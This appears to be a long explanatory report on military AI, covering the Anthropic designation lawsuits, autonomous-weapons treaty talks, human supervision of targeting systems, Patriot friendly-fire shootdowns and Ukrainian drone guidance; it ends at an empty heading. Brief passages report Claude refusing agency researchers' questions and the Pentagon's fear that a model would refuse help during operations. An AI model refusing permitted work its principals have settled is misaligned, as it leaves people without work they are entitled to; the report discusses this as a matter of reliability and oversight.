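| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

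In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her order lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but bars it from punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

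The appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery.

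Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic later resolved them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. Anthropic's assertion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations, unless he meant only operations that had gone ahead.

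Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

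That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic claims to have kept. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

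Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic feared that its model would attack the wrong people, and the department feared that it would refuse to help during an operation and troops would die. Both would be failures of reliability, and both are hard to rule out in a model that its designers do not fully understand. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). But unpredictability is a reason to doubt any frontier model, even one whose maker accepts all of the Pentagon's terms.

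### Whether the maker or the government should decide

A developer knows things about its model that a buyer does not, such as how it failed in internal tests and when an update changed its behaviour. When a company warns a customer against using its product for a dangerous task, the warning is also more credible because the company is giving up revenue.

Like the Pentagon, however, the developer cannot explain why an opaque model produced a particular output, and it may never have seen the terrain, enemy decoys or classified sensors that the model would have to handle. Its judgment may also reflect its politics or concern for its reputation. Another company that badly needs a contract could just as easily understate its model's faults.

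Those who side with the government argue that voters can remove it and courts can review its actions, while nobody elected the head of an AI company. A supplier that could veto lawful operations would be making part of a country's defence policy. Troops might also come to depend on a model and lose it during a war because the supplier disapproved.

But a model may be unable to do a job that is lawful. A commander may lawfully attack a column of tanks, for example, even if a given model can't find it. The claim to democratic authority is also weaker when the department writes the rules that limit its own weapons. Senator Schiff's bill would let Congress, which is also elected, set some of those limits.

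A developer's knowledge of its model is a strong reason for it to disclose what the model does badly and to refuse to sell it for those tasks. It is a weaker reason to let the developer decide individual operations after the sale. The government's authority justifies buying from another supplier, but punishing a supplier for its warning is a mistake even in purely military terms, because officials who have to approve an opaque system need its maker to be frank about its failures. Other makers may be less frank after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

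A contract is a crude limit on a system that performs well. If a future Claude model completed 2,995 realistic trials without a wrongful attack, the exception in Anthropic's contract would still forbid its use in a fully autonomous weapon until the company agreed to change it. Such results would answer much of Amodei's objection about reliability, but not his demand for oversight. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could buy a worse model from a company with no such exception.

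The exception does not affect munitions that use a small neural network from another supplier to recognise tanks. It also does not cover decision support, since Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses. An officer could still approve a strike on a target that an opaque model had recommended.

### What the negotiators in Geneva removed

A treaty could bind every supplier and armed force in the states that joined it. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus.

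The members asked a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to formulate "elements of an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN preparatory committee.

Later that month, UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* relayed a Washington Post report on the last stage of the drafting. According to the report, the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of a provision on ethics, requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a duty for a person to verify any AI-selected target before a strike.

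An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, supports only part of this account. It calls for "due regard for ethical considerations", so there was an ethics provision to remove. It does not contain the words "predictably" or "reliably", or a duty to verify targets. If the account is right, negotiators added all three after December and then removed them. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that campaigners also accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, but the campaigners did not confirm these particular deletions.

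Losing the word "predictably" may matter less than it seems, because the December draft already prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. If that clause survived, it would impose much of the same requirement. The draft has no close equivalent for "reliably", but without a maximum error rate, each state would have decided for itself how reliable a weapon had to be.

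A duty to verify every target would have changed far more, because it would have amounted to a ban on autonomous attacks. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. No weapon could lawfully operate that way if a person had to verify each target before the strike. So either the wording was narrower than UNN suggests, or states that want to use such weapons were unlikely to accept it.

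### How an opaque weapon would fare under the draft

Under the December draft, states should use testing, guidance and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The draft does not require anyone to explain a particular output, so proven results can largely replace an explanation.

The hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles would meet many of the conditions, including the limits on area, time, type of target and learning during the mission. The draft allows automatic deactivation as an alternative to a human command, so jamming would not disqualify the drone. But if the army has tested the drone only in the desert, it would struggle to show that it can predict the drone's effects on farmland.

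The draft also calls for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. Retraining the drone's network overnight would probably qualify. This requirement suits neural networks better than the US rule on new "operating states", because it depends on how the change affects the weapon's behaviour. However, most of the draft's measures are worded as things that states "should" do, which would leave governments a lot of freedom even in a binding treaty.

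### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026)). About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

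Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Delegates were still arguing over a few words in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak.

The experts now have two years to write the text and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The decision creates no new restrictions on weapons.

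Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. Supporters of a treaty fear gaps in accountability because the law of war places duties on states and people rather than on machines (Al-Monitor (2026)). The December draft gives the Russian and American position some support, since several of its prohibitions repeat existing law, which already bans attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine selects the targets.

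Existing law is very general. It does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search, how large an area it may cover, or when an army must review a retrained network. A treaty could settle these questions and give other states specific rules to hold a government to. But it would do little about the most advanced weapons if the states that build them refused to join, which is why supporters accepted a weak mandate rather than lose the United States and Russia. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described the problem as one of balance between the countries that have the power and those that have the majority.

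### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports the ICRC's concern that unpredictable weapons make it hard to protect civilians as the law requires. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts all others.

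An ICRC working paper (2026) proposes limiting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are objects such as tanks and warships that are military no matter who uses them. A house occupied by enemy troops is a lawful target only because of how they are using it, and a sensor may not detect that they have left.

The effect of a ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on how the treaty defined "unpredictable". If users had to foresee every output, hardly any weapon with a large neural network would be allowed, however few mistakes it made. If they had to know how often the weapon errs and under what conditions, a well-tested opaque system could be allowed in the conditions covered by its tests. The second definition is more useful because it gives an army a reason to test its weapons thoroughly and use them only in those conditions.

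The ban on targeting people would apply however well a weapon performed in tests. The drone could still attack armoured vehicles, although there are people inside them. An autonomous gun that picked out enemy soldiers would be illegal even if it killed fewer civilians than human troops did. Simpson and Müller's standard might permit that gun, and banning it could lead to more civilian deaths in some battles. An advantage of the ban is that inspectors could often tell from a weapon's design that it targets people, without relying on an error rate that its owner had measured in secret.

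## What human supervision adds

Contracts, treaties and military rules often rely on a person who can refuse or stop an attack as the last safeguard. How much protection this person provides depends on what they can see, how much time they have to decide, what they can check for themselves, and what the system does if they do nothing.

### One supervised attack

In a hypothetical case, a captain in an operations room uses a decision-support system that searches drone video for enemy vehicles. The system marks a lorry on her screen, labels it "rocket launcher, 94%", and shows buttons to approve or reject a strike. The lorry will be among houses in 90 seconds.

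The human supervisor has a small, blurred picture and the network's confidence score of 94% for its label. She can't assume that 94 out of 100 such labels are right unless testers have checked. She also doesn't know how often the network has mistaken a mobile crane for a launcher.

According to an essay in Just Security on a report for the Red Cross, a human supervisor needs to know the uncertainties, assumptions and biases behind an output before she can judge it. An infrared camera, for example, cannot show the colour that may distinguish an ambulance from an army lorry. A program might assume that anything flying towards it at more than 300 knots is a threat, although airliners also fly that fast. A system that looks for people with guns will be biased against farmers who carry them to protect livestock. Programmers can tell the supervisor about a rule they wrote, but nobody can list all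 the assumptions of a trained network.

She can look at the picture again, but this is a weak check. If the network misidentified a ladder under a tarpaulin, she may well make the same mistake. A better check uses information the system did not have. She could call a patrol near the road or consult a list of the day's aid convoys, though in 90 seconds she may have time for only one call.

Human supervision can mean that a strike needs an operator's approval, or that the system attacks unless she stops it within 30 seconds. If a ringing telephone distracts her, a targeted lorry drives away under the first arrangement, but under the second a wrongful attack could go ahead and kill a family.

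### How the time runs out

An officer who receives n recommendations an hour has an average of 3,600/n seconds for each. Suppose that 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, and that a proper check takes her three minutes and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose also that when she runs out of time, she approves the remaining recommendations unread.

| Recommendations per hour | Seconds for each | Share she can check | Wrong ones | Caught | Approved by mistake |
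|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 180 | 100% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 33% | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 240 | 15 | 8% | 12 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

When the system makes more than 20 recommendations an hour, the supervisor still catches at most 0.8 errors an hour, and she misses more as the rate rises. She could refuse to approve anything she hasn't checked, but then the force could attack at most 20 targets an hour, however many the system finds. A commander who bought the system for its speed is unlikely to welcome that. She could instead glance at every picture, but then she would catch only the obvious errors.

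Some real systems have cut human working time by far more than this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets from imagery and other data. With 20 people, the corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, each target received about a hundredth of the human working time. The older cell may have spent much of the extra time moving data between computers rather than checking it, but a clerk who types in coordinates by hand might notice that they point to a school.

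In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Armed forces can test whether approval works as a check by adding known errors to an officer's queue during exercises. It works only if she is less likely to approve a wrong recommendation than a right one. If she approves 97 per cent of the sound recommendations and 95 per cent of the false ones, her approval does little except delay strikes and give others someone to blame when one goes wrong.

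### What people do when a machine disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

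| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers 68 per cent of the time with an animated humanoid and 65 per cent with a machine that communicated through a text box. They were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the task seriously.

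Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had little way of knowing that the robot's answers were random. Nobody told them which answers had been right, and on average they rated their confidence in their own at only about 55 out of 100. Online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, which was a reason to defer to it often. The number of disagreements was a poor clue, because a participant who was right 70 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a partner who was right 90 per cent of the time in about four rounds out of 12, compared with six for the random robot. The experiments therefore show people trusting a machine without evidence rather than ignoring evidence against it. Such trust is still dangerous in war, where a system's advice can become worthless in new conditions without anyone telling the supervisor.

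In a much larger experiment, people changed their minds less often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and was right or wrong.

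Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are modest, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. It is more worrying that members of the general public relied little more on an AI described as extensively tested, which raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

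Future officers did better on the same task, which Kahn and colleagues gave to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the right answer from a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers followed it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent of the comparison group's (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

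The result is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. The cadets answered three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. They came from one country rather than nine, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the public's 52 per cent, though the analysis allows for this. Kahn and colleagues add that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This is poor evidence that people reject good advice, because the figure probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer and there was nothing to change. The 516 cadet trials they counted are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

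### What officers say about trust

People often say they distrust military AI. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, found that participants often questioned a robot's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Holbrook's participants might have said the same before they changed their answers, but the tasks were different, and it is reasonable to trust a machine more with visual recognition than with moral judgment.

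In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint experiment among serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), concerned AI that helps with strategic decisions. He randomly varied several features of an invented system to estimate how much each one affected the officers' answers. For a related study of AI on the battlefield, he varied nine features, including how the force used the system and who oversaw it.

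A January 2024 article for the Brookings Institution reports that service members generally doubted the merits of fighting alongside AI in an imagined war with a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how regulators oversaw it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), by the same author, had already warned that officers may approve such technologies without trusting them. If so, a commander can learn little from their approval about whether they believe the system works.

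Neither surveys nor simulations can show how these officers would act in combat. Volunteers who make a mistake kill nobody, and they are not exhausted or under fire. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. Stress and lack of time could make officers defer more, while knowing that real people will die could make them more careful. Participants also saw only 10 or 12 targets, and wrong advice was common, whereas a supervisor of a good system may see thousands of targets and very few errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on an aid when it is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

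### Overriding a system that is usually right

The difficulty is greatest when the system is better than its supervisor at judging targets. Suppose it recommends 1,000 attacks on tanks, of which 990 are correct and 10 would hit civilian vehicles. The supervisor examines each target herself and judges 90 per cent correctly, both when the system is right and when it is wrong. She vetoes nine of the 10 wrongful attacks but also 99 of the correct ones, so only nine of her 108 vetoes, or 8 per cent, are right.

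In general, if the system is right with probability s and the supervisor with probability h, and their errors are independent, the share of her vetoes that are right is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + s(1 − h)]

With h at 90 per cent, improving the system from 99 to 99.9 per cent reduces this share from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent. As the system improves, a larger share of her decisions to stop it are wrong. Like the experts who watched AlphaGo's move 37, she may be most tempted to object when the system has found something she has missed.

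Her vetoes spare 11 tanks for every wrongful attack they prevent. A commander who considers one wrongful attack worse than 11 missed tanks should still want her to make all 108 vetoes.

She is likely to learn the opposite from experience. If she spares tanks, they may fire on her own side within the hour, and her colleagues will tell her so. She won't hear about the nine civilian vehicles she spared, because there is no wreck to investigate. An attentive supervisor who learns from the results she can see will therefore learn to defer to the system. If the enemy then changes its camouflage and the system's error rate rises from 1 to 20 per cent, she may keep deferring out of a habit that used to be sensible.

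The USS Vincennes case shows how hard it can be to tell whether human supervisors trusted a system too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Wood partly blames too much confidence in the system. If Kahn and colleagues are right, training that simply urged crews to trust their equipment less would be the wrong remedy.

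A supervisor adds most when she knows something that the system does not. A patrol's radio report that a wedding party is using the road gives her a much better reason to stop an attack than a second look at a blurred picture would. An armed force could give her fewer targets to review and more sources of information. It could also plant false targets in exercises and tell her afterwards which of her vetoes were right and which let a tank escape.

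### Training with a system as handlers train with dogs

In July 2026 Wood expanded his comparison with dog handlers into a proposal for people who work with opaque systems. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave the way they do. Wood thinks supervisors of AI need to know a system as an owner knows a dog, and also need some technical knowledge. In his view, they should be able to sense when a system is likely to go wrong, even if they cannot say why.

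Wood wants handlers to be present while engineers train the network, before the system enters service, so that they can learn what data it uses and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to judge whether using it there was lawful and call off the strike if it was too dangerous. After a mission, handlers would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Preparing handlers this way would be more demanding than a short course on operating the system, but it would give them some basis for a quick decision when there is no time to examine the data.

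Wood recognises weaknesses in the comparison. A network's fault spreads to other drones, unlike a dog's mistake, and AI fails for reasons that no dog handler has to consider, such as jamming or training data that an enemy has corrupted. Handlers may also become too fond of their machines. Wood recalls a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully asked a repair shop to rebuild his robot, "Scooby-Doo", and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He suggests attaching handlers to the program rather than to any one machine, so they can sacrifice a drone without losing the partner they know.

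Software updates are a harder problem, because engineers can retrain a network overnight, while a dog's temperament rarely changes that quickly. Suppose a handler has learned that her drone hesitates over tractors and needs watching near farms. After an update, it may handle tractors perfectly but start to attack horseboxes. Her experience with the drone is then worse than having none, because she relaxes where she should be watching. Even if she had a say in the retraining, she would know only what the engineers had intended, not what else had changed in the drone's behaviour.

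An army could test her familiarity with the system directly by showing her 100 recorded scenes before each mission period and asking her to predict what the system will do in each. If she predicts 90 correctly with the old version and 65 with the new one, she would have to train again with the new version before supervising it. Many of the scenes should show the system making a mistake, because otherwise she could score well on an accurate system by always predicting that it will be right.

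Another difficulty is that handlers learn from a system's mistakes, and a very good system makes few. If it errs once in 1,000 engagements, a handler who watches 2,000 will see about two errors, which is hardly enough to develop an instinct for them. Trying to break the system would reveal more errors, but they might not resemble the ones it makes in war. A dog also shows fear or excitement in its posture, whereas a network's confidence score can be just as high when it is wrong as when it is right. Wood argues for the proposal by analogy, without an experiment comparing handlers with ordinary operators. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run and should include an unannounced update to the system.

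### Judgment and speed

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses his own mistake to argue for human judgment. In August 2009 his platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

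He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he wants it to inform the person who decides, not replace that person. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But a child crouching beside a road in a war zone could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to infer which. In his view, AI calculates probabilities but does not judge, and more data will not change this.

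The story supports his conclusion less than he suggests, because human judgment failed. Ramos had experienced soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, and still got it wrong. The agreement may itself have misled him. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see enemies in a moving shape, so three reports may have been little better evidence than one. A machine that does not receive the radio messages could provide a more independent check. His account does show that a person can recognise a mistake at once and take responsibility for it, which no weapon can do. Tests are needed to find out whether soldiers also make fewer mistakes than machines in such places, because one soldier's experience cannot show this.

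The case for taking people out of some decisions rests mostly on speed. A paper by RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster. Missile defence is the clearest example. If a ship detects a missile 18 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second, its crew has 20 seconds to stop it. If four missiles arrive together, an officer who must approve each shot has less than five seconds for each, because the gun also needs time to fire. A captain can use her judgment earlier, by deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic while airliners are nearby.

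Ramos would probably accept that example, since the sea is one of the places where he thinks such weapons may work. The two arguments conflict more directly in a town where enemy drones attack soldiers faster than anyone can respond. Soldiers may die there if a person must approve every shot, but dropping that requirement may kill civilians. An automatic weapon that fires only at incoming drones avoids part of this choice, because it is easier to distinguish a drone in the air from a civilian than a man in a window.

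There is much less reason to hurry when the target cannot move. An enemy headquarters in a concrete building will usually still be there in an hour, and the officer who approves the strike could use that hour to check whether the building has become a school. If she has only 15 seconds, that is because her own side has decided to attack hundreds of such targets in a day.

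## What combat use has shown so far

Armed forces have used automated weapons and AI targeting systems in several wars but have published little about how often these systems were wrong. The fullest record concerns the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two aircraft from its own side in 2003. Its crews trusted it in conditions where it was unreliable. Opacity in the strict sense was not the problem, because Patriot used rules written by engineers rather than a trained neural network.

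### Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and launches interceptor missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, so the machine decides both what an object is and whether to attack it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. Early studies he took part in suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable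 against ordinary aircraft, and the army at first instructed crews not to use it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. The batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives matching totals for American units, which destroyed nine missiles and two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one, but a US Army account reports no deaths or injuries.

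The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed crews to shoot at such missiles in self-defence.

As a check, commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready", but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there, and destroyed it.

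That is Hawley's 2017 account. His 2007 report and the board's summary describe the second case more simply, as a system classifying an aircraft as a ballistic missile. The difference matters to engineers because they would need one repair for software that misjudges a real object and another for software that reports an object that isn't there. An army board of inquiry found that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the finding relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

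The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars. Their "largely automatic" way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles.

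Patriot's error rate depends on what the two shootdowns are compared with. They were 18 per cent of the engagements by American units but only about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. The board also points out that the batteries had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would put the error rate at around one in a million observations or lower. Pilots can use the rate per flight to judge the danger of flying near a battery, but an operator deciding whether to stop a shot needs the rate per engagement, which is far higher because so few of the objects in the sky were enemy missiles.

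### How earlier success encouraged trust

Patriot became famous in the 1991 Gulf War for intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles. The army's project manager claimed that it had succeeded against 70 per cent of them. In April 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this claim did not support it. That September, GAO reported that nobody could say precisely how well Patriot had done, because the army had not collected the necessary data. Only about 9 per cent of engagements had left strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16 per cent had left weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the interceptor had come close. The true success rate could have been higher, since an interceptor can destroy a missile without leaving such evidence.

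Even a well-supported figure of 70 per cent would have measured only how often Patriot stopped real missiles, not how often it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls of this kind in 1991, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war. In his view, the army's self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

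Operational tests also showed the army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". After 1991 the army gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. The army was therefore relying more on the system while its crews became less able to notice when it was wrong.

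Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of software upgrades still produced similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script.

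### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian attack drones carry a camera and a small explosive charge, and a pilot steers them by watching the video. Russian jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres, so Ukrainian firms sell modules that guide the drone over that distance. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, locks on to it and hands over control, and the module's software steers the drone into it.

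The best-known hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies confirmed these figures to Bondar, but the report includes no flight logs that an outsider could check.

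The comparison may also overstate the software's effect. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets without it, according to the same report, so if the best units received the modules first, some of the improvement would be due to their pilots. The report adds that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This does not independently confirm the hit rates, because it is roughly what they imply. A hit rate of one in ten means about ten launches per hit, and a rate of three in four means fewer than two.

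Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes and sells such modules, gives similar numbers. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, he cites preliminary results from one brigade in which the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Bondar also interviewed him for CSIS. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the higher hit rates in April 2026, taking them from the CSIS report. None of these accounts contains an independent check of the figures. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

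These hit rates do not show which strikes were wrongful. If a pilot marks a civilian van by mistake and the drone strikes it, the flight counts as a hit. CSIS reports that a hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, but doesn't say how often civilians were within that radius.

The number of engagements is also uncertain. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. According to manufacturer's documents cited in VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, one model, the Bumblebee, had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. The same article describes a strike on a warehouse near Borysivka, where scouts had seen signs of a Russian drone team. After jamming had defeated two ordinary drones, a Bumblebee crew locked on to the building and handed control to the drone. It lost its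 link near the ground and still hit the wall, but the crew's side could not tell whether the strike had injured anyone inside.

### Drones that may choose their own targets

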